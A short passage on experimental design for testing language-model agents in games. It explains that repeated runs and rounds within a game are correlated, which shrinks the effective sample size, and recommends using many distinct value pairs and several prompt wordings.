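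Repeating a game many times does not produce many independent results. Cobben and colleagues ran 278 scenarios five times with each of 13 models, and on average 92 per cent of the outcomes matched the most common one for that scenario. If repeated runs of the same game have a correlation of 0.8, playing 45 games five times gives about as much information as 54 independent games, far short of the 225 needed. Erdogan and colleagues note that their own margins of error have the opposite limitation, because they reflect differences between markets but not between repeated answers to the same prompt.

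Rounds within a game are not independent either, because each agent reacts to what has already happened. Lorè and colleagues therefore treated each pair of agents, with all ten of its rounds, as a single unit when calculating margins of error. For the computing slot, playing 225 different pairs of values once each is much better than playing 45 pairs five times each. Researchers should also use several wordings of the prompt, since a single wording could cause the same misunderstanding in all 225 games.
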